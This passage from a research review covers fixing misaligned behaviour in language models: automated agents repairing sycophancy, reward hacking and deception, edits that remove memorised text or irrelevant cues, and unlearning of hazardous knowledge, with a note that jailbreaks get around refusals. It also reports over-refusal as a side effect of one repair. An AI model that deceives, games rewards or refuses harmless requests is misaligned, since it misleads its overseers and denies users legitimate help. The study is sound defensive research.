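*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, makes a wider comparison of internal edits and retraining. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to repair ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, reward hacking and deception, but not emergent misalignment. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They could use any kind of training or steering, but each method had to produce a new set of weights within about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

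For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, which discourages methods that fix only one form of a fault. When the researchers used a single prompt-injection benchmark instead, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and made the model worse on a third.

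Most of the methods changed the training data and the training objective. Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 56% relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers, 28% on preference training and 14% on self-distillation, in which a model learns from another version of itself. Activation steering supplemented training in 24%. The winning method for deception fine-tuned the model on its own answers. It used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. The agent changed only the attention layers, hoping to leave stored knowledge intact. It chose those layers based on earlier research and did not search for the components responsible for deception.

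The best method for sycophancy used an internal edit only to produce better training targets. It steered one copy of the model away from a sycophancy direction and trained a second copy to match the first copy's next-word probabilities, so the finished model needed no steering. To find out which part mattered, Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated the search with fewer tools. The table shows the percentage of the gap that the best method closed in each search. "Feedback" measures excessive praise for a user's work, and "advice" is based on ELEPHANT.

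| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuning and self-distillation | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

Self-distillation accounted for most of the improvement, and the rest seems to come mainly from steering. This is some of the best evidence that an internal edit can improve on retraining alone, though each row of results comes from a single search on one two-billion-parameter model. Most of the sycophancy remained. The third benchmark tests whether a user's stated belief changes the model's answers to factual questions, and an overall score of 26.4 implies that even the best method closed only about 8% of that gap.

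A test on a larger model used only training data, unlike the main experiments. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best solution needed about 2,400 examples, and the repaired model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model.

### When is an internal edit worth it?

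The choice of method for emergent misalignment seems to depend mostly on what the developer has available. If the developer has a few hundred good examples and permission to change the weights, short retraining is simpler than steering and nearly eliminates the broad misalignment. Steering with the assistant feature does about as well on the same kind of test and takes effect immediately, so it could help while the developer prepares a proper repair. Editing during training better suits a developer who can see the risk in advance and wants the model to keep what it learns from the data.

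Interpretability may be more useful for noticing the problem than for repairing it. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active once 5% of the examples were bad. The misalignment score was still zero then, and rose only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They could also have found the feature without knowing what to test for. When they ranked all 2.1 million features by how much their activity had changed on the training data alone, the toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. A person would still have to recognise these features as a warning, and confirming that they cause misalignment requires a test for misalignment.

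Retraining can also harm behaviour it was not meant to change. In the automated study, the best methods lowered the models' scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the study's check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. In a separate search on a model with 32 billion parameters, the method with the highest safety score, 48.0, refused too many harmless requests. The best method that passed the check for such refusals scored 21.6. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether any of the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

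## Removing memorised text and other learned noise

Emergent misalignment comes from wrong training examples, but correct examples can also teach a model things nobody wanted. People call at least three of these things noise. A model can memorise passages and recite them, including private or copyrighted text. It can pick up an irrelevant cue, such as a pronoun that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. And fine-tuning on a narrow subject can bias it towards that subject, even when the user asks about something else.

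### Finding memorised text by its curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to suppress recitation without a list of passages to forget. The team works at Goodfire. Their edit relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move. If a trained model's weights move a small distance t in some direction, the loss rises by about

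½ · c · t²

where c is the curvature in that direction. When c is near zero, the direction is flat, and one can move the weights along it at little cost.

The curvature is high on a single memorised passage, because a small change to the relevant weights spoils the exact wording, but it is low when averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction in the weights supports a passage that occurs once in 10,000 texts. Its curvature might be 1,000 on that text and 0 on all the others, which averages 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of only 2, but on every text, so its average is 20 times higher. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove a lot of memorised text at once.

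An exact calculation would need a table with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large. Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, they ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and recorded the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradients g that come back to its output. They averaged these into two smaller tables:

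A = average of a·aᵀ and G = average of g·gᵀ

The eigenvectors of A are input directions vⱼ, each with an eigenvalue μⱼ that shows how strongly the texts use it. The eigenvectors of G are output directions uᵢ, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that shows how strongly the loss responds to it. One can then write the matrix as a sum of components,

W = sum of Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

and estimate the curvature of each component as λᵢ·μⱼ. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the others to zero. If the λs are 4 and 1 and the μs are 5 and 1, the four products are 20, 5, 4 and 1. The first already makes up two thirds of the total, so with a 60% threshold the edit would drop the other three.

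### How much recitation the edit removes

The researchers edited two sizes of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. In the 7-billion-parameter version, they kept 60% of the curvature in two matrices in each of three late MLP blocks. They tested passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt, and famous quotations whose last 8 tokens it could supply.

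For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that learns which individual weights to switch off. It needs a forget set of memorised passages and a retain set of ordinary text, and it raises the loss on the first while keeping it low on the second. They also tried a simpler edit that ignores curvature and drops the smallest components of a matrix. The table shows the percentage of passages that each model still recited exactly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

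| Model | Edit | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Smallest components | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | None | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Curvature | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.5 |
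| OLMo 2 1B | Smallest components | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.9 |

BalancedSubnet's forget set contained only training passages, and its effect carried over poorly to the quotations. The curvature edit did much better on the quotations. It also left the model more fluent, whereas the BalancedSubnet model often answered a memorised prompt by repeating the word "measure". But in the larger model, the edit that doesn't use curvature did about as well, so calculating curvature seems to matter mainly in the smaller one.

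The edit still relies on some labelled data, because Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to choose the layers and the threshold. They don't claim to have erased the memories, and when they shifted the position of the prompt, the average length of text recited verbatim rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

Some well-known texts survived the edit. The edited 7B model still correctly continued the preamble to the US Constitution when given its start. Repetition may explain this, since the argument from averaging works best for text that the model has rarely seen. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) separates memorised sequences that occur up to five times in the training data from those that occur more often. Splitting the curvature edit's results in a similar way would show whether it mostly removes the rarer sequences.

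### Why arithmetic and facts suffer

The next table gives the 7B model's accuracy on other tasks, in per cent.

| Task | Original | BalancedSubnet | Curvature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 76.4 | 75.6 | 81.2 |
| Science questions, fact supplied | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| TriviaQA, source text supplied | 76.0 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 76.6 | 64.8 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 77.9 | 59.8 |
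| GSM8K maths problems | 67.5 | 61.0 | 44.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 27.2 | 11.6 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 45.6 | 39.6 |

The curvature edit had little effect on logic or on questions that supply the necessary information, but it lowered the model's GSM8K score by a third and its score on recalling facts by up to a quarter. BalancedSubnet lowered both scores much less. A developer who can list the unwanted passages might well prefer it, although it has side effects too, such as reducing the model's accuracy at sorting words from 13.6% to 0.4%.

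In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model reasoned exactly as before and set up the right addition, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. This suggests that the edit damages calculation more than reasoning, though not all of the edited model's answers followed the original model's so closely.

Tasks also differed in how strongly they activated the flat components. Memorised text activated them about 1.6 times as strongly as the science questions did, and arithmetic and TriviaQA were closer to memorised text than to the science questions. The edit generally did more harm to tasks that relied more on these components.

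Facts can be lost because curvature is averaged over many texts. Very few texts depend on who runs a particular company, so the weights that store the answer have low curvature on average, like those that store a passage seen once. Accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. Low average curvature shows that a model rarely uses something, but not whether it is worth keeping.

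The drop in arithmetic accuracy is harder to explain because numbers are common. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* compares arithmetic to the multiplication tables that people learn by heart. Each sum is rare, so a model that stores many separate sums would store them in flat directions. But Merullo and colleagues concede in the same paper that the flat directions might instead contain a precise and sophisticated mechanism that the model needs for few texts. Either explanation would account for the drop.

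Goodfire also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has suggested that models might do better with less knowledge and only a "cognitive core". The edit gives this idea some support, since the model loses much of its memorised text but can still do logic. However, the edited model can't add reliably. This matters less in a product that gives the model a calculator and lets it look things up. Goodfire also suggests training useful abilities back in after the edit, but the team has not tried this.

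### When is the flat part noise?

The method works best when the memorised content is useless by design. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training pictures. After the edit, the classifier repeated 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct label for 66.5% of those pictures, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

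Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea in models small enough to calculate each layer's curvature without the K-FAC approximation. They added 500 randomly labelled images of random noise to the training data of a small classifier. When they kept only about 45 of the sharpest directions in the first layer, the model still recognised real images almost as well as before, but gave the memorised label for fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no cut-off separated memorisation from the ability to recognise real images.

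The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, 10% of the real images had wrong labels. Curvature separated the true task from the memorised errors across the whole model when it was measured only on correctly labelled images. When it was measured on a sample of all the training images, the separation appeared only in some individual layers. The edit therefore works best when the developer already knows which examples are bad.

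Bernstein and colleagues also worked out a simple linear model that shows how useful knowledge gets lost. Each example has r informative features and d random ones with a variance of 1, and there are n examples. An informative feature stands out from the random ones only if its variance is above

1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 90 random features and n − r = 1,000, this comes to 1.3. An edit that drops the weakest directions can't separate informative features below that level from noise. In this model, removing some of the weak directions helps when many labels are wrong, even though it also removes useful information, but it is best to remove nothing when few labels are wrong.

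None of this lets a developer target a single passage for removal. Removing one passage, or a whole subject such as hazardous biology, requires an unlearning method with a forget set. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate the choice of forget set along with the edited model, because that choice affects how well an edit suppresses a text and how much else it preserves.

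### LASER and the puzzle of rare facts

An older result seems to contradict the damage to rare facts. In 2023, Sharma, Ash and Misra, in *The Truth is in There*, introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which writes a weight matrix as a sum of components ordered by size,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

and keeps only the largest. Doing this to one matrix in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, raised its accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0%, and the gains were largest for facts that rarely appear in the training data. Perplexity on the training text rose only from 4.8 to at most 5.0.

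On the questions that LASER corrected, the original model had often answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-J with only the small components of the matrix, it produced common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as another language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the small components had been overriding a correct answer stored in the large ones. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) also links the improvement to associations with generic words in the feed-forward (MLP) layers.

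The two results are compatible because Sharma and colleagues searched for the matrix, layer and cut-off that worked best on each task, whereas Merullo and colleagues chose their edit to suppress recitation and then measured its other effects. A LASER edit that helps with one set of questions may harm others. The gains also varied by model and task. On the same factual questions, Llama 2 improved only from 35.6% to 37.6%, and on HotPotQA, which requires longer answers, GPT-J did not improve at all.

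LASER doesn't distinguish wanted from unwanted information either. On a set of short biographies, one setting raised GPT-J's accuracy at naming a person's profession from 75.6% to 82.1%, and another raised its accuracy at naming their gender from 70.9% to 97.5%. Someone who wants a model to ignore gender needs a more specific method.

### Removing an irrelevant cue

If every doctor in a set of training biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier can get every answer right from pronouns alone. Marks and colleagues developed a method for such cases, called SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affect the classifier's output. A person then read the passages that activate each feature, decided which features were irrelevant to the task, and set those to zero.

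In their test on professions, the researchers found 67 features that affected the classifier and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language. Setting these 55 to zero almost completely removed the classifier's dependence on gender. It worked as well as choosing 55 features using balanced data, in which gender no longer predicts profession. Human judgement can therefore replace balanced data when a developer has none.

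*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) later applied the method to Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, with a language model in place of the human judge. Removing the features made the biased classifiers more accurate for both models. The results were similar without any judge (a correlation of 0.81), so most of the improvement probably came from the initial ranking of the features.

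*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained an autoencoder specifically for the subject of the biographies. Compared with a general autoencoder, it raised accuracy on professions from 88.5% to 90.2%, and the lowest accuracy for any combination of profession and gender from 76.0% to 88.5%. But for this version the paper used balanced data to choose the features, so the results don't show whether a person would have found them.

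All three tests use a classifier that performs one narrow task, so it can lose most of its features without harm. Removing a chatbot's gender features might make it choose the wrong pronouns, which these tests would not detect.

### The tilt left by a narrow fine-tune

A narrow fine-tune can affect a model even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, others had become misaligned through bad advice, and one had acquired a love of cats from number sequences. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

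δ = average of [h(fine-tuned) − h(original)]

When they translated δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words concerned the subject of the fine-tune. Adding a multiple of δ to the activations made the subject obvious. For example, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking began to write about a cake-baking method when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tune for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

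To test whether the tilt was useful, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation that lies along δ with the original model's value. The fine-tuned models then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the tilt were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse at it, but this also happened when the researchers replaced unrelated directions. Every document in such a fine-tune shares a subject, so a model can reduce its loss by always tilting towards that subject.

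The researchers made the data less uniform by mixing up to 80,000 ordinary web texts into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding as few as 4,000 weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded the level for naming the general subject. However, some relevant words remained in Qwen3 1.7B, and Llama 3.2 1B learned noticeably less of what the fine-tune was meant to teach. Concept ablation during training, which had worked well against emergent misalignment, was of limited help here.

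These models are extreme cases. Fine-tuning on a somewhat broader professional subject left a weaker trace, and ordinary chat training left little or none. Fine-tuning on a company's own support tickets would probably leave a trace somewhere in between.

### Does cleaner training make the edit unnecessary?

Changing the training data is mostly enough to correct the tilt. The developer controls the fine-tuning data, web text is easy to get, and nobody has to find a direction in the model or choose how strongly to edit it. For irrelevant cues, the better method depends on whether there are examples in which the cue doesn't go with the usual answer. If there are, adding them to the training data is simpler than inspecting features. SHIFT is more useful when there are no such examples, provided that a person can recognise the cue.

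In direct comparisons, better training also beat editing on noisy data. Merullo and colleagues' image classifier reached 77.2% accuracy when trained with only correct labels, so the edit recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. Bernstein and colleagues studied a small transformer that first learned to solve new regression problems but later memorised its training problems instead. Removing flat directions from one MLP block closed about half the gap to the best earlier version of the model, so stopping training earlier would have worked better.

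Memorised text is harder to prevent. Removing duplicate documents from the training data evidently doesn't stop memorisation, since *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), which suppresses recitation by pruning attention heads, took 20,000 memorised sequences from each of two Pythia models trained on a corpus without duplicates. Retraining a large model to remove a few passages is rarely affordable, and most companies that customise a model never see its original training data. OLMo is an exception because its data, checkpoints and training recipes are published. According to Ai2, which develops OLMo, this allowed Goodfire to intervene during training and not only in the finished model.

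Training may also make a later edit more precise. Merullo and colleagues trained their image classifier with different amounts of weight decay, a standard setting that pulls weights towards zero. More weight decay generally separated the directions used for memorised pictures more sharply from those used for other pictures. They did not test this in a language model.

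## Removing hazardous knowledge and what else is lost

Hazardous knowledge is accurate and partly useful, so it is harder to remove cleanly than a memorised passage or an irrelevant cue, which few users would miss. Vaccine designers need many of the same facts as someone trying to make a virus more transmissible. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around a refusal with a jailbreak. A jailbreak could not reveal knowledge that the model had actually lost.

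Unlearning methods are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, using a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of harmless text. The better methods can bring the model's score on hazardous questions close to chance. They also remove harmless knowledge from the same field, and this loss hardly shows up on the usual tests of general ability.

### The WMDP benchmark

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) to test for dangerous knowledge without publishing dangerous questions. Experts in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions about precursors and components of what an attacker would need, and about closely related topics. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the version presented at the machine-learning conference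 ICML has 3,668.

To check that the public questions work as a proxy, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. The two models they tested scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan that would help someone build a weapon.

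### Representation misdirection

In the same paper, Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It trains a model until its activations on hazardous text are of little use to its later layers. Let h(t) be the activation at one chosen layer for token t, and h₀(t) the activation of a frozen copy of the original model. The researchers draw a random vector u of length 1 and keep it fixed throughout. The loss has two parts,

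forget loss = average over the forget set of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over the retain set of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

and training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. The number c sets how long the target vector is, and α sets how strongly the method protects other text.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 20. The forget loss then pulls the activation for every hazardous token towards the target (12, 16), whatever the token means. Two technical terms that started at (1, 3) and (2, −1) end up at nearly the same point, so the later layers can no longer distinguish them. The target is also much longer than an ordinary activation, and Li and colleagues found that this makes it hard for later layers to process.

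The forget set contained biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. Training never used the WMDP questions and changed the weights of only three layers. The researchers did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, and MT-Bench scores for conversation on a scale of 1 to 10. LLMU, SCRUB and SSD are older unlearning methods.

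| Model | Edit | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr 7B | LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr 7B | SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr 7B | SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | None | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi 34B | RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
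| Mixtral 8x7B | None | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

Guessing scores 25% on WMDP, so RMU removed more than four fifths of Zephyr's margin over guessing in both subjects, while MMLU fell by only one point. The older methods removed less of the hazardous knowledge and did more damage to the model's other abilities. After SCRUB, the model could hardly hold a conversation but still scored 51.2% on MMLU, so here too multiple-choice accuracy did not reflect severe damage.

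Later work suggests that RMU disrupts the model's answers more than it erases what the model knows. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, showed that misdirection makes the model less confident in its next words, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, much of the effect comes from filling the activations with junk, and removing it restores a good part of the knowledge.

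A model can also score low on WMDP because it favours one answer option, which pulls its score towards chance whatever it knows. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found that a small Gemma model chose option A on 62% of questions after they applied RMU, up from 25% before.

RMU works less well in middle and later layers, so Dang and colleagues proposed Adaptive RMU, which scales the target with the length of the original activation. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives this target as β·‖h₀‖·u. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its own method lowers WMDP accuracy more than RMU does on two small models, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

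### How an average hides damage

MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. If unlearning lowers accuracy by 20 points on 5% of the questions and leaves the rest alone, the average falls by

0.05 × 20 = 1 point

which is what Zephyr lost. When Li and colleagues looked at individual subjects, they found that college biology and college computer science had survived, but accuracy in virology and computer security had dropped sharply. If every subject counted equally, both of these could fall by 28 points before the average fell by one.

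The questions in these two subjects are introductory, so RMU removed knowledge that students need. The choice of retain set probably contributed. Li and colleagues collected harmless texts on biology and security, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because training on retain texts close to the forget set restored the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove. However, general text gives little indication of which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues suggested that a developer could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. This limits the harm from imprecise unlearning but does not make it more precise.

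### Gradient ascent and preference-based unlearning

Most unlearning methods that retrain a model fit one general form, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give in their survey. Training minimises

λ₁ · forget loss + λ₂ · retain loss + γ · distance from the original weights

where the last term is optional. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

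Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. It reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so that training makes the text less likely. The ordinary loss, −log p for a text with probability p, has no upper limit. Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% raises it as much as lowering p from 100% to 1%, so training can keep lowering the reversed loss long after the model has stopped producing the text. This distorts weights that also support other knowledge.

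Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget text as the rejected answer in a preference pair that has no preferred answer. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. In the simplest version, each text's push on the weights is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2r / (1 + r)

This weight is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and only about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less likely, so training pushes less hard as the model forgets. The variant SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model. UNDIAL instead trains the model to match a version of its own predictions in which the unwanted words have lower scores.

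### Damage at three distances

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten fields by meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each field. They unlearned each set separately in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. After each run, they measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages from the same field and on passages from other fields.

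In all six combinations of model and method, the average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller elsewhere in the same field and smallest in other fields. For one combination, Llama with gradient ascent, the researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. The table gives the results for that combination.

| Text | Perplexity multiplied by | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after |
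|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same field | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other fields | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Quiz scores on passages from unrelated fields fell by almost a third as many points as scores on the passages the researchers wanted to remove. The damage was smaller for passages further from the forget set, but it never disappeared entirely.

NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage, but they also forgot much less, since they raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5–65%. To compare runs at equal forgetting, Su and colleagues divide the damage elsewhere by the damage on the forget set:

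ρ = log(perplexity ratio on other text) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A perfectly selective method would have a ρ of 0, and a method that damages everything equally would have a ρ of 1. Using the averages in the table, ρ is about 0.78 for the same field and 0.52 for other fields, so gradient ascent was hardly selective by this measure. It looks somewhat better on the quiz, perhaps because a model can assign a low probability to a passage and still correctly answer a question about the fact in it.

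Su and colleagues then tried to predict ρ before any unlearning, using about 80 measurements of the texts alone. The most informative measurement was the distance between the forget set and the other text. To calculate it, they turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaged the embeddings of each set and measured how far apart the two averages were. Damage was greater when the sets were closer together, and it also tended to be greater when the passages in the forget set resembled one another. Properties of the other text on its own mattered less.

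For a field absent from the predictor's training data, the best of three statistical models explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ, depending on the language model and unlearning method. Picking the best of three after the fact inflates these figures. The paper is also inconsistent about how well the predictor ranks cases by risk. For UNDIAL on Llama, it reports a rank correlation of at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another, apparently for the same test. A developer could still use such a predictor to decide which subjects to check first. Su and colleagues did not test RMU, and their forget sets were ordinary encyclopedia text.

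### Harmful and harmless uses of the same knowledge

Distance between subjects helps little when harmful and harmless uses belong to the same subject. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a benchmark for this case, with 2,583 pairs of examples on 68 concepts, such as encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. In each pair, one example uses the concept to do harm and the other uses it legitimately.

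They first fine-tuned models on both halves of every pair, then applied an unlearning method with the harmful halves as the forget set and the legitimate halves as the retain set. A judge model rated answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and answers to legitimate questions for usefulness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they trained one model only on the legitimate examples and another on those examples plus refusals of the harmful requests.

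| Training | Qwen2.5-3B: harmful | Qwen2.5-3B: useful | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Llama-3.1-8B: useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| SimNPO | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| RMU | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Legitimate examples only | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
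| Legitimate examples and refusals | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

Unlearning methods that reduce harmfulness equally can differ greatly in what else they destroy. UNDIAL, RMU and SimNPO all lowered Qwen's harmfulness to about 0.2, but UNDIAL more than halved the usefulness of its legitimate answers, while RMU and SimNPO reduced it only slightly. Gradient ascent removed the most harm, but also almost everything else. Qwen's usefulness fell far below the 0.33 it had scored before any of this training, even though the retain set consisted of exactly the examples it should have kept.

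RMU and SimNPO compare well, but they left about a third of the harmfulness, and SimNPO left more than that in Llama. The model trained only on legitimate examples did better on both counts. Training with refusals also reduced harm much further than RMU did, but it made the model somewhat less useful, and the reduction in harm does not show whether the model still has the knowledge.

The results probably understate what a carefully tuned method could do, because Kale and Harris used the same untuned settings for all models. But the test was easy in some ways. The models had learned the harmful examples just before unlearning, and an older model had written the harmful answers while a newer one had written the legitimate ones, so differences in style could have helped to tell them apart. The benchmark also leaves out catastrophic hazards such as bioterrorism.

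No method was reliably good at particular concepts. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods in Qwen, but among the three worst for all four in Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that an edit that works in one model will spare the same knowledge in another.

### Protecting harmless knowledge by projection

If one knew which directions in the activations harmless questions use, one could forbid the edit to touch them. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, takes this approach with the legitimate questions from ConceptGuard. For each weight matrix to be edited, he records the activations h that enter it while the model reads these questions, and computes

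K = average of h·hᵀ

He keeps the leading eigenvectors of K that together account for a chosen share of the total, usually 95%, and collects them as the columns of a matrix V. The projection P = I − VVᵀ removes everything along those directions. Any change ΔW to the weights then takes the form ΔW·P, so that for an activation h made up only of protected directions,

ΔW·P·h = 0

and the edit has no effect on it at all.

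Ronchetti applied this in two ways. The first uses gradient ascent on hacking-related text to train only a small projected add-on to the weights. The second edits the weights directly, without training, by finding the main directions used by hazardous text and subtracting them where the projection allows. The table gives percentages for three of the four models he tested. The last column is the share of ConceptGuard's harmful requests that the model answered instead of refusing.

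| Model | Edit | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | None | 49.3 | 73.9 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Projected training | 48.0 | 72.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Direct edit | 48.2 | 73.2 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 41.1 | 57.1 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Projected training | 40.6 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Direct edit | 39.1 | 54.6 | 40.9 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | None | 38.4 | 52.4 | 78.0 |
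| Granite 4.2 3B | Projected training | 28.1 | 32.3 | 66.9 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | Direct edit | 31.5 | 41.1 | 73.2 |

Projected training made Qwen refuse far more harmful requests but barely changed its knowledge of the subject. Ronchetti concedes that the method mostly steers a model towards refusals it already tended to give. SmolLM3 almost never refused, either before or after the edit. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge. Projected training lowered its WMDP score by 10 points, but also lowered its MMLU score by 20. The direct edit made Gemma answer more harmful requests than before.

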